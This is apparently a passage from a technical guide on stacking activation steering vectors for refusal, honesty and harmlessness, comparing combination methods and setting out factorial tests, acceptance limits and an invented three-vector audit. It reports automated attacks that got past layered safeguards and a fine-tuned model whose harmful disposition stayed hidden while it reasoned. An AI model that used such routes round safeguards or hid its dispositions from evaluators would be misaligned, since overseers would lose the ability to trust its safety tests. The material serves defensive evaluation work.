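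| | Subbiah and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | Writing styles | Language, length and refusal |
| Strength of each vector | Strongest effect that keeps coherence at 75 or more | Best balance of effect and relevance |
| Separation | One layer, if both vectors work best at the same layer | At least eight layers between language and the others |
| Comparison | The same vectors used alone | A prompt |

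Some traits compete more than others. A model can change language without changing what it refuses, but two writing styles have to appear in the same sentences. The choice of strengths also made the writing test harder. If each vector is close to the limit the model tolerates, two together are likely to exceed it. Kang and colleagues chose strengths by a score that falls as soon as relevance drops, which probably left more room for a second vector.

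Comparing with a prompt can also hide interference, because two vectors may each lose much of their effect and still beat the prompt, particularly if the prompt works badly. Prompting often failed to change refusal, so it was easy to beat for stacks that included the refusal-related vector. Asking for a short answer usually works, so prompting was probably harder to beat on conciseness.

Kang and colleagues instead explain their results by the angles between vectors. Their vectors were nearly orthogonal, apart from a slight positive cosine between language and conciseness in late layers. On Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal-related vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors had the highest late-layer cosine with it. Kang and colleagues call this preliminary support. The evidence is also indirect, because they compared the vectors at the same layer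 but added them at different layers, well before the late layers where they found these cosines.

A safety team should expect results closer to those of Subbiah and colleagues, because refusal, harmlessness and honesty all affect how a model answers the same dangerous request and so interfere with each other more than language and refusal do. The team also needs to know how much of each vector's effect remains when the vectors are combined, which it can learn only by comparing the combination with each vector used alone.

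### Orthogonalising

Orthogonalising removes from one vector the part that lies along another:

v′ = v − (v·u)u

Let u be the refusal vector and v the honesty vector from the example, with a cosine of −0.3. Trimming honesty against refusal gives v′ = v + 0.3u. If the engineer adds u and v′, each at strength 8, the push along refusal is back to 8, because v′ contributes nothing in that direction. But v′ adds only 7.3 along the original honesty direction, and u still subtracts 2.4. The net push along honesty is 4.9, down from 5.6 in the plain sum.

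| Method | Push along refusal | Push along honesty | Length of the combined push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, strengths of 8 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| Honesty trimmed against refusal | 8.0 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| Refusal trimmed against honesty | 4.9 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| Both turned equally until orthogonal | 6.7 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| Plain sum, strengths of 11.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 13.5 |

Turning both vectors equally until they are perpendicular corresponds to TSVM, the merging method that replaces the tasks' directions with the nearest perpendicular set. This divides the loss evenly between the two vectors, whereas trimming one leaves the other unchanged.

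Every row of the table is a multiple of u plus a multiple of v. For example, trimming honesty against refusal has the same effect as a plain sum with strengths of 10.4 for refusal and 8 for honesty. For fixed vectors added at one layer, orthogonalising is therefore a rule for choosing strengths, and a plain sum with the right strengths can produce the same activations.

It does make the tuning easier, because the engineer can adjust the strength of the trimmed honesty vector without changing the push along refusal. Raising the strength from 8 to 8.8 brings honesty back to 5.6. Raising it to 11.4 brings honesty back to 8 and makes the stack identical to the last row of the table.

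Restoring both vectors to their full push makes the combined push 43% longer than in the original sum. That increases the risk of incoherent text and reduces the original activation's share of the result after normalisation. The strengths needed rise steeply as the vectors conflict more. Both would have to be 14.5 at a cosine of −0.45, as between the "concise" and "expert" tones, and 80 at −0.9.

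Ogasawara and colleagues tested orthogonalising on the model they wanted to be warm but not sycophantic. With the warmth vector alone, the warmth score was 66.0%.

| Llama 2 7B Chat | Sycophancy (lower is better) | Warmth (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Both vectors, plain sum | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both vectors, orthogonal addition | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Both vectors, orthogonal coordinates set | 51.5% | 43.0% |

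Orthogonal addition recovered 12 of the 36 points of warmth that the plain sum had lost, without making the model more sycophantic. The steered model was still far less warm than the unsteered one. The researchers suggest that the remaining loss comes from an overlap that orthogonalising can't remove. Even after orthogonalising, the model's average activations for sycophantic replies and for cold ones stayed close together.

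It isn't clear what the orthogonal addition changes. The paper's method converts an activation into coordinates, one for each vector, changes the coordinates and converts the result back. Adding α to the coordinate for u and converting back gives h + αu, which is the same as the plain sum. The change of coordinates therefore can't account for the 12 points.

The paper gives no formula for this variant, but an appendix mentions removing sycophancy from the warmth vector, which would be ordinary trimming. The scores better fit the reverse, removing warmth from the sycophancy vector. Warmth and sycophancy point in similar directions, so steering towards one and away from the other creates the same kind of conflict as steering towards two vectors with a cosine of −0.3. In that case trimming helps the vector left intact, and here warmth improved while sycophancy stayed the same. Anyone reusing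 the method should check the published code to see which vector it trims.

### Setting coordinates

The bottom row of that table replaces the coordinates instead of adding to them. Ogasawara and colleagues split the activation into a part made from the steering vectors and a remainder r, then choose new coordinates t:

h = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + r

h′ = t₁u₁ + t₂u₂ + r

Scaling each coordinate sets the average for examples without the trait to −1 and the average for examples with it to +1. The size of the edit depends on the activation, so this method has no counterpart among the merging methods, which add fixed updates.

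The researchers compared the methods on pairs of closely related traits, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, whose vectors had cosine similarities of 0.62 to 0.87. They scored each trait by how strongly Llama 2 preferred the answer that matched it on two-choice questions. Range is how far one trait's score could move while the other trait stayed fixed. Sensitivity is how much the score varied when the other trait's strength changed.

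| Method | Range, other trait at −1 | Range, other trait at +1 | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.55 | 1.79 | 1.51 |
| Setting one trait, then the other | 3.22 | 3.04 | 0.98 for the first, 0.36 for the second |
| Setting both in orthogonal coordinates | 3.22 | 3.51 | 0.83 |

Nearly all the extra range on this test came from setting the traits rather than from orthogonalising them. Orthogonal coordinates treat the two traits evenly, because neither trait overwrites the other.

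Other tests gave less favourable results. When a language model judged free text on a ten-point scale, setting one trait after the other gave a range of less than 0.2. Orthogonal coordinates gave ranges of 2.2 to 3.3, not much more than the plain sum's 1.9 to 2.8. On Qwen3-8B, orthogonal coordinates gave a larger range than the plain sum when the other trait was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54) but a smaller one when it was at +1 (0.38 against 0.62).

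Raising the power-seeking coordinate also moves the activation along the coordination direction, even though the coordination coordinate stays the same. This movement can affect later layers.

Setting coordinates is particularly risky for refusal because it erases the difference between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction, so the model may refuse both. Changing a coordinate only when it is below a threshold, as Herbster and colleagues did for honesty, reduces this risk.

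### Gating with MAT-STEER

Gating avoids some conflicts by applying each vector only to the tokens that need it. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, use training to find both the vectors and the gates. Their method, MAT-STEER, edits an activation as follows:

h′ = h + G₁(h)θ₁ + G₂(h)θ₂ + …

G(h) = σ(w·h + b)

Each θ is a steering vector, and w and b are the learned parameters of its gate. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If w·h + b is −3, the gate is 0.05 and the vector has almost no effect. If w·h + b is 2, the gate is 0.88 and the vector applies at nearly full strength.

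Training mainly makes the edited activations from undesirable replies resemble the activations from desirable ones. Three penalties discourage the gates from opening on activations that are already desirable, from opening more often than necessary on the others, and from relying on vectors with large cosines between them. The last penalty is soft, so the vectors for related attributes can still overlap somewhat. The method then rescales each edited activation to its original length, which prevents the combined push from growing as more vectors are added.

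In the refusal and honesty example, each vector keeps its full push of 8 on tokens where only its gate opens. Where both gates open fully, each push falls to 5.6 before the rescaling. Gating therefore helps least when a request needs both behaviours at the same token. Merging needs no separate gating, because the effect of a weight edit already depends on the input.

Nguyen and colleagues used MAT-STEER to steer Llama-3.1-8B for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias at once. According to figures that Ogasawara and colleagues quote, scores improved from 49.9% to 61.9% on truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% on toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% on bias. In a separate test of helpfulness, coherence and similar qualities, judges preferred MAT-STEER's replies to those of the best competing steering method 55.8% of the time.

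Rival teams have had less success with MAT-STEER. Ogasawara and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published scores for the unsteered model. In their tests, a Llama-3.1-8B chat model without steering scored 89.0% on toxicity, so MAT-STEER's gains there aren't comparable with the published ones. Ghasemi and colleagues trained MAT-STEER to bring out pairs of personality traits, and the average score rose only from 1.42 to 1.51 out of 10. When they steered a Llama 3 model towards helpful, coherent and concise replies, MAT-STEER made all three scores worse than with no steering. MAT-STEER may not have had its best settings, because they were testing it as a competitor to their own method and, in the second experiment, chose its strength on only 48 prompts.

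A team that adds a new attribute has to train the gates again. A safety gate also has to recognise dangerous requests, including disguised ones. Goyal and Daumé found signs that harmful requests in adversarial form can look harmless in a model's activations. If a gate stays closed on such a request, the model answers it without the safety vector.

### One joint rotation with ORBIT

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, turns the activation towards a combined target instead of adding to it. It works in five steps and needs no training:

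1. For each trait, find two directions from contrasting examples: the difference of means, b, and the main axis of the variation that remains.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find one set of perpendicular directions that covers all of these, and call the space they span the trait space.
3. For each token, compute a gate for each trait, g = max(0, −h·b). The gate is zero if the activation already leans towards the trait.
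4. Multiply each trait's b by its gate and add the results to get a target direction t.
5. Turn the part of the activation inside the trait space until it points along t, keep its length, and leave the rest of the activation alone.

h′ = (length of the part inside the trait space) × t/‖t‖ + (the part outside)

ORBIT's closest counterpart among merging methods is TSVM, which also uses singular value decomposition to separate overlapping directions. Unlike TSVM, ORBIT computes a new compromise between the traits at every token. It also acts at every layer, on the normalised copy of the activation that the attention and MLP steps receive. The length stays the same, so the stack can't grow and crowd out the rest of the activation.

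Suppose a token's component is −4 along refusal and −1 along honesty, the two directions have a cosine of −0.3, and each trait's second direction has no effect. The gates are 4 and 1, so the target is 4 parts refusal to 1 part honesty. The rotation moves the refusal component to about 4.5 and the honesty component to about −0.2. Refusal gets most of the correction because it started further from its goal. If the honesty component had been slightly positive, its gate would have stayed closed, and the turn towards refusal could have made it negative. The honesty gate could then open at the next step and partly correct this.

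Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with the plain sum on conversational tones and on personality traits, including empathy, humour and deception. A language model scored how strongly each reply showed the target traits. These are the average scores for Llama-3.1-8B, out of 10.

| Targets | Unsteered | Plain sum | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 6.09 |
| Three tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |
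| Two personality traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |
| Three personality traits | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |

Both methods scored between 86 and 90 out of 100 on coherence. ORBIT was much better on personality traits, but the plain sum matched it on three tones, both on this model and on Qwen-2.5-7B. Accuracy on six general tests mostly stayed within 3 percentage points of the unsteered model's.

Average scores can hide a trait that got worse. On Llama-3.2-3B with three tones, the score for the least successful tone fell by about 1 point on average with both ORBIT and the plain sum. With two personality traits on that model, ORBIT improved 57% of traits according to the paper's text and 81% according to its table, both well above the plain sum's 32% and 42%. For "concise" and "expert", the most opposed tones, ORBIT raised the scores only from 5.75 to 6.38 and from 7.50 to 7.69.

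A rotation can only redirect what is already in the trait space, so it has little effect if the traits are barely present. ORBIT therefore has an optional boost, which adds a multiple of each trait's vector after the rotation wherever that trait's gate is open. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score for pairs of traits was 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with a boost of 1, while coherence fell from 86 to 82. Doubling the boost to 2 cut coherence to 57. So much of ORBIT's effect on this model came from gated addition, which has the same limits as other kinds of addition. Ghasemi and colleagues didn't measure refusal or harmful compliance, so ORBIT's value for combining safety interventions is still unknown.

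### A classifier's gradient with K-Steering

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, do without separate vectors. Their method, K-Steering, trains one small neural network to read an activation and give a score for each behaviour. While the language model runs, the method moves the activation in the direction that improves those scores fastest:

h′ = h − α∇L(h)

L(h) = (average score of unwanted behaviours) − (average score of wanted behaviours)

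If the classifier were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and the method would reduce to adding an average of fixed vectors. A non-linear classifier can give a different direction for each activation, so in principle it can account for interactions that a plain sum ignores. The closest counterpart in merging is to train one model on all the data together instead of merging separate models.

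The researchers compared K-Steering with averaged vectors on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They measured success with a second classifier that read the model's final layer, and K-Steering scored higher for one, two and three behaviours. This measure may favour K-Steering, because the second classifier had the same design and training as the one that guided the steering. A language model's judgements of the replies matched the classifier's in only 10 of 15 cases, even though the researchers had picked the cases where the classifier measured the largest differences. Random guessing would produce at least 10 matches about 15% of the time.

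In later tests by Ghasemi and colleagues, K-Steering barely changed the replies. For pairs of traits on Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 4.90 on tones and 1.82 on personality, compared with 4.98 and 1.69 for the unsteered model. This may be because moving an activation can raise a classifier's score without changing what the model writes. The gradient is also reliable only near the current activation, and Oozeer and colleagues found that several large steps degraded the output.

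A simpler way to learn from joint examples is to make one vector for the whole combination. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored more than 2,100 role-played characters on eight personality dimensions. For each of twelve combinations, they added up the relevant scores, picked the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. They tried to reconstruct each joint vector as a weighted sum of the matching single-trait vectors. These fitted better than unrelated vectors but left a substantial part of the joint vectors unexplained.

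That remainder may contain something that separately made vectors don't capture. It may also be partly noise, since each group had only ten characters. The researchers didn't test whether the best weighted sum would steer just as well. A safety team could try the same approach with examples of honest refusals and dishonest compliance, but it could adjust only the resulting vector's overall strength. To rebalance honesty and refusal, it would have to make a new vector.

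### Deciding which aim gives way

When safety vectors conflict, the method used to combine them determines how safety aims are prioritised. With a plain sum, which aim is weakened depends on the vectors' strengths. With orthogonalising, it is the aim whose vector the engineer trims. ORBIT and K-Steering rebalance the aims at every token, so a team can't say in advance whether honesty or refusal will be weakened on a particular request. This makes both methods harder to approve for a safety stack, even where their average scores are better.

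If harmful compliance has a strict limit, it makes sense to leave the refusal vector intact and trim the others against it. The engineer should then check the remaining strength of each trimmed vector against its own dose-response curve. If the honesty vector does little below a push of 5, the 4.9 in the example isn't enough, and the engineer has to raise its strength until honesty recovers or coherence starts to suffer. Trimming protects only the refusal direction that the engineer measured. In the refusal-overlap audit, removing that direction left most of the damage in place.

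Applying the vectors at separate layers is worth trying alongside a tuned sum, because it needs no training and each vector keeps its own strength. Gates and rotations are harder to build and explain, so a team should have evidence from its own model that they protect refusal better than a tuned sum does. If no method can apply every vector strongly enough while keeping the text coherent, the team should remove one vector and produce that behaviour another way, such as by fine-tuning.

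## Test the whole stack and decide whether to use it

A safety system can perform worse than you would expect from testing each part separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this gap in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older chat model. The safeguards included input filters, a separate model that flags dangerous requests, classifiers that read Vicuna's activations, and a system prompt that encourages refusal.

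The researchers attacked each safeguard alone and recorded which harmful requests got through. They predicted that a request would get through the combined system if it had got through every safeguard in it. For the six weaker safeguards, they predicted that 47% of the requests would succeed, but 57% did. This prediction already accounted for safeguards that fail on the same requests. Multiplying the six failure rates, as if the failures were independent, would have given about 14%.

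The prediction was less accurate for over-refusal. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused at least once. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model generates its reply, so they also change the input to the others.

None of these safeguards was a steering vector, so the figures don't apply to steering vectors. But stacked vectors all edit the same residual stream, which gives them at least as much opportunity to affect one another.

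### Eight conditions on the same prompts

A factorial test runs every combination of interventions, with each one on or off. Three interventions A, B and C give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions: none, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. The team runs the same prompts through all eight, with the same judge and settings.

Let Y be the score in each condition. With C off, the interaction of A and B is YAB − YA − YB + Y0, as before. With C on, it is YABC − YAC − YBC + YC.

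The two-way interaction is the average of these. The three-way interaction is the second minus the first:

three-way = YABC − YAB − YAC − YBC + YA + YB + YC − Y0

A large three-way interaction means that C changes how A and B affect each other. The team should then report the interaction between A and B separately with and without C, because the average describes neither case.

Published studies may define interactions differently. In *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) trace one convention to the statistician Frank Yates, who halved the two-way interaction so that it would have the same precision as the average effect of each treatment. His three-way interaction is a quarter of the one above. A report should therefore include the formula it uses for interactions.

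One of the trials they discuss shows how a factorial test can detect an interaction. Researchers sent smokers text messages meant to strengthen their capability to stop, their opportunity to stop, both or neither. A month later, 41% of those who got neither kind were abstinent, compared with 43% of those who got either kind alone. Testing each kind separately would have suggested about 45% for the two together. The actual figure was 31%, an interaction of 31 − 43 − 43 + 41 = −14 percentage points.

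The same review describes two ways to choose which components to keep. An older procedure first selects components by their average effects, then revises the selection to account for interactions. Its developers now recommend comparing the expected results of whole combinations. That suits a safety stack better because users will encounter only one of the eight conditions.

### When there are too many combinations

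Testing every combination of five interventions takes 32 conditions, and six interventions take 64. A fractional design runs only a chosen subset. Walwyn and colleagues describe an experiment on feedback to hospital staff that tested six changes in 32 of the 64 possible combinations. Running a subset causes aliasing, which means that some effects can't be told apart. In a standard half-fraction with six interventions, each two-way interaction is mixed with a four-way interaction, which is usually small enough to ignore. Three-way interactions are mixed with one another.

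Testing only four of the eight combinations of three steering vectors is a bad idea. If you run only A, B, C and ABC, for example, you can't separate the average effect of A from the interaction of B and C.

A safety team with many vectors can also build its test around the stack it wants to deploy. It runs the full stack, the stack with each vector removed in turn, each vector alone, and no steering. For six vectors, that makes 14 conditions instead of the 64 needed to test every combination. The team then adds any pair that the earlier screening flagged. This design shows what each vector contributes to the full stack, but it can miss an interaction between two vectors that a third cancels.

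### How many prompts the test needs

Interactions are harder to measure than simple effects because they combine the noise of four scores. If the model refuses 85% of harmful requests and each condition has its own 400 independent prompts, the standard error of a two-way interaction is:

√(4 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 400) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points

An interaction of 5 points would often go unnoticed in such a test. To detect it with 80% power, meaning four times out of five, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the team needs:

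n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,600 prompts per condition

Running the same prompts in every condition lowers this number. Each prompt then has its own interaction value, and the standard error depends on how much these values vary. An openly dangerous request that the model refuses in all four conditions has an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so it adds no noise. If the scores in every pair of conditions have a correlation of ρ across prompts, reusing the prompts multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ.

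| Effect | Standard error, 400 separate prompts per condition | Prompts to detect 5 points, separate | Prompts to detect 5 points, paired, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way, third vector off | 3.6 points | 1,600 | 800 |
| Two-way, averaged over the third vector on and off | 2.5 points | 800 | 400 |
| Three-way | 5.0 points | 3,200 | 1,600 |

A correlation of ρ = 0.5 is a fair starting guess. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the paired difference is about equal to the variance of one model's score. For two models of similar accuracy, that implies a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation may be higher for steered versions of a single model, but strong steering could also make it lower, so the team should estimate ρ from a pilot run.

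Sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging them also helps. Wang found that in paired comparisons, variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest difference that would be significant was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaged answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a single-model example in which two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

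All these figures assume independent prompts. If a team writes 100 dangerous requests in 16 adversarial forms each, the resulting 1,600 prompts provide far fewer than 1,600 independent pieces of evidence. Treating each request and its variants as one cluster when calculating standard errors corrects for this. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

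Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token, is a poor way to make test results more consistent. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions. It also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed always had their model choose the most likely token, and 6.3% of responses still changed when they reran the same prompts in different batches.

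Testing eight conditions on several outcomes also makes false alarms more likely. Three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction on six outcomes make 24 tests, so about one will look significant at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares many language models by fitting one statistical model to all the scores, with a separate term for each question. The same analysis works with the eight steering conditions in place of the language models.

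### Percentages or log-odds

Suppose the unsteered model refuses 80% of harmful requests, either of two steering vectors alone raises this to 90%, and both together raise it to 95%. Measured in percentage points, the interaction is 95 − 90 − 90 + 80 = −5, which looks like interference.

In log-odds, however, the interaction is close to zero. The odds of refusal are 4 to 1 without steering and 9 to 1 with either vector alone, so each multiplies the odds by 2.25. If the two effects combined without interacting, the odds would be 4 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 20.25 to 1, or a 95.3% refusal rate, close to the measured 95%. Each vector alone halves harmful compliance, from 20% to 10%, and using both halves it again, to 5%.

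The 5-point shortfall exists because refusal can't exceed 100%. Adding percentage points predicts 100% refusal for two such vectors and 110% for three. Log-odds are therefore better for predicting a stack's effect from its members, but percentages are better for deciding whether to deploy it, because they translate directly into the number of dangerous answers users will receive. The team should choose the scale for each purpose before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever one makes the interaction disappear.

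An effect that changes direction does so on every scale, including percentages, odds and log-odds. In the smoking trial, adding the second kind of message raised abstinence from 41% to 43% among people who got no other messages, but lowered it from 43% to 31% among people who did. If a vector improves an outcome alone but worsens it in the stack, by more than chance would explain, the team has found a real conflict.

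### Controls

An eight-condition test shows that something changed. The controls below narrow down why, and whether the result will hold outside the test.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A random vector of equal length in place of one member | That any push of that size would have had the same effect |
| Several strengths, below and above the planned one | That the result depends on one lucky or unlucky setting |
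| Tasks that nobody used to build or tune the vectors | That the vectors work only on prompts like their own examples |
| Adversarial prompts, including some written against the full stack | That the model is safe only when requests are plainly worded |
| Long conversations | That the effect fades, or repetition builds up, after the first reply |
| A second judge, and people who check a sample | That the result reflects one judge's errors |
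| A separate category for incoherent replies | That garbled text is passing as safe |
| The same condition run twice | That ordinary variation explains the difference |
| Step-by-step reasoning switched on and off | That reasoning is hiding a side effect |

If refusal falls when an honesty vector joins the stack, the cause may be the vector's direction or crowding after normalisation. A factorial test can't separate these explanations, but a test with a random vector of the same length can. If the random vector lowers refusal just as much, crowding is the more likely cause. A single random vector can be unusual, so it is better to use several.

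Testing on unseen tasks matters because tuning rarely covers the way people use the model. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on short questions, such as how to become a better public speaker. When the same vectors steered summaries and emails, many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, while the style of a tweet became stronger.

The tests also need to include different kinds of attack. In the layered-safeguards study, the classifier on middle-layer activations blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of those rewritten by an automated attack. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of requests under one kind of attack and 19% under another. A fixed list of known attacks is a fairly weak test, because an attacker can keep adjusting a prompt until the whole stack fails.

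A judge can also bias the result in ways that a larger sample won't fix. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated judge declined to score 240 of 8,003 responses. A second judge, from another developer, classified 167 of these as harmful answers. Counting the declined cases as safe would have understated the attacks' success by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards. A person who labelled 618 responses, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge, found 494 harmful, while the automated judges found 402. Disagreement that large could easily hide a 5-point interaction.

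An evaluation should count incoherent replies separately from refusals and harmful answers. Suppose a stack clearly refuses 86% of harmful requests, answers 4% and produces garbled text for 10%. The 4% harmful compliance rate may understate the risk, because the model might have complied with some of the garbled 10% at a slightly lower steering strength. Any coherence cutoff should apply to each reply, because a good average can include many unreadable ones.

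The last row of the table comes from research on fine-tuning. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to safety questions looked no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Steering might not behave the same way, but testing with reasoning off takes little effort, and operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

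### Acceptance limits

A limit is the worst result the team would accept on an outcome. The team has to set it before the test, because afterwards they could make almost any result look tolerable. Some limits are absolute, such as a maximum rate of harmful compliance. Others are relative to the unsteered model, such as a maximum loss of mathematical skill. It can also help to require each vector to keep a minimum share of its solo effect, but this doesn't replace an absolute limit, because a vector can keep 90% of a small effect and still leave the model unsafe.

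A stack should not pass just because testing finds no significant interaction. With a standard error of 3.6 points, a measured interaction of zero is compatible with a real loss of 7 points. Testers should instead assume that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and certify the model only if the data reject that assumption, as Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) do in *Noisy but Valid*. Their method also corrects for an imperfect judge, using a smaller set of replies that people have labelled.

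Let the detection rate be the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate be the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake. The limit, restated in the judge's terms, is:

judged limit = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × limit

With a detection rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 2% and a limit of 12%, the judged limit is 2 + 0.88 × 12 = 12.6%. The team then subtracts a margin for chance:

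margin = 1.645 × √(J(1 − J)/n + L²D(1 − D)/n₁ + (1 − L)²F(1 − F)/n₀)

J is the judged limit, L the limit, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The judge scores n replies, and people have labelled n₁ harmful answers and n₀ safe ones. With n = 1,600, n₁ = 100 and n₀ = 300, the margin is 1.9 points. The stack passes if the judge flags less than 10.7% of its replies.

Under this rule, a stack whose true rate is 12% or more has at most about a 5% chance of approval. A good stack with a true rate of 9% would still fail about one time in four. Roughly half of the variance behind the margin comes from uncertainty about the judge, so labelling more replies by hand would help about as much as testing more prompts. The labelled replies should come from the steered model, because a judge may make different mistakes on the steered model's text.

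If the team approves a stack only when it passes the test for every outcome, the team doesn't need to correct for testing several outcomes, because a stack that breaks any limit would still have to pass the test for that limit. But if the team picks the best of several candidate stacks, that stack has to pass again on new prompts, because its lead may be partly due to luck.

### Report the worst outcome

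In an average, a gain on one outcome can offset a failure on another. Suppose a stack gives honest replies 95% of the time, refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers only 30% of harmless ones. The average is 73%, which might look decent. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is 65%. It falls faster than the average when one score is low, but even 65% gives little hint that the model fails to answer most harmless requests. The worst score, 30%, makes the problem obvious.

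Ghasemi and colleagues use a stricter version for improvements, called geometric gain. It is the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes, made negative unless every target improved. For example, gains of 6 and 6 with a loss of 1 average +3.7 but have a geometric gain of −3.3.

The sign of the geometric gain is the useful part. Because the formula uses the size of each change, a stack with two gains of 1 and a loss of 1 scores −1, which looks better than −3.3 even though the loss is the same and the gains are smaller. Geometric gain can rank stacks that improve every outcome, but it shouldn't be used to rank the others. To decide whether to use a stack, the team needs to know its worst outcome relative to that outcome's limit. The geometric mean can then help the team choose among the stacks that pass.

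Harmful compliance averaged over ten kinds of attack can be low even if one of them nearly always works, so the team should also check the rate for each attack. When the samples are small, though, the highest measured rate tends to overstate the problem. If the true rate is 5% for all ten attacks and each is tested with 100 prompts, the highest measured rate will typically be 8% or 9%. The team should test each attack with enough prompts, or test the worst one again, before it rejects the stack.

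### An invented audit of three vectors

A team wants to apply refusal, honesty and harmlessness vectors together in its chat model. It has tested each vector alone, chosen strengths and decided to add a tuned sum of the three at one layer. The refusal vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the harmlessness vector and −0.3 with the honesty vector.

Before running any combination, the team writes down its limits and predictions. It predicts the full stack's scores by adding the vectors' separate effects in log-odds. It also names over-refusal as the most likely failure, because the refusal and harmlessness vectors overlap and could overshoot.

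Each outcome has 1,600 independent prompts, which the team reuses in all eight conditions. The pass marks for the first three outcomes use the formula of Feng and colleagues, with the judge's error rates from the example above. The other two pass marks allow only for sampling error, because the team scores mathematics by exact answers and identifies incoherent replies with a fixed coherence cutoff. The mathematics pass mark also assumes a correlation of 0.7 between conditions.

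| Outcome | Limit | Score needed to pass | Predicted for the full stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance under attack | At most 12% | 10.7% or lower | 5.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | At most 10% | 9.0% or lower | 8.1% |
| Honesty under pressure | At least 70% | 74.2% or higher | 81.4% |
| Mathematics | At most 3 points below unsteered | At most 1.8 points below | 1.2 points below |
| Incoherent replies | At most 2% | 1.4% or lower | 0.8% |

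On these predictions the full stack would pass everything. The team then runs the eight conditions. All figures are percentages.

| Vectors active | Harmful compliance | Harmless requests refused | Honesty | Mathematics | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 3.0 | 55.0 | 85.0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 8.0 | 5.5 | 54.0 | 84.6 | 0.6 |
| Honesty | 28.0 | 3.0 | 82.0 | 84.4 | 0.7 |
| Harmlessness | 17.0 | 4.5 | 55.0 | 84.8 | 0.5 |
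| Refusal and honesty | 9.8 | 5.8 | 78.0 | 83.9 | 0.9 |
| Refusal and harmlessness | 5.6 | 13.5 | 53.5 | 84.2 | 0.8 |
| Honesty and harmlessness | 19.4 | 4.6 | 81.0 | 84.1 | 0.7 |
| All three | 7.1 | 14.0 | 77.0 | 83.4 | 1.2 |

The full stack fails because it refuses 14.0% of harmless requests, well above both the limit and the prediction. It passes on the other four outcomes. An average would have hidden the failure: with every score expressed so that higher is better, the average of the five outcomes rises from 82.3 without steering to 87.6 with all three vectors.

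The factorial design traces the problem to the refusal and harmlessness vectors. For the percentage of harmless requests refused, their interaction is 13.5 − 5.5 − 4.5 + 3.0 = 6.5 points without the honesty vector and 14.0 − 5.8 − 4.6 + 3.0 = 6.6 points with it. The three-way interaction is therefore only 0.1 points, so the honesty vector barely changes this interaction and removing it wouldn't solve the problem.

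The refusal and honesty vectors also conflict, but less strongly. The full stack scores 4.4 points lower on honesty than predicted, and the interaction between these two vectors lowers honesty by about 3 points. The stack still clears the pass mark, so the team records the loss and doesn't try to fix it.

A control run replaces the harmlessness vector with a random vector of equal length. The stack then refuses 6.1% of harmless requests, close to the 5.8% with refusal and honesty steering alone. The extra refusals therefore come from the harmlessness vector's direction, not its length. Halving the harmlessness vector's strength lowers the refusal rate only to 9.6%, which still fails.

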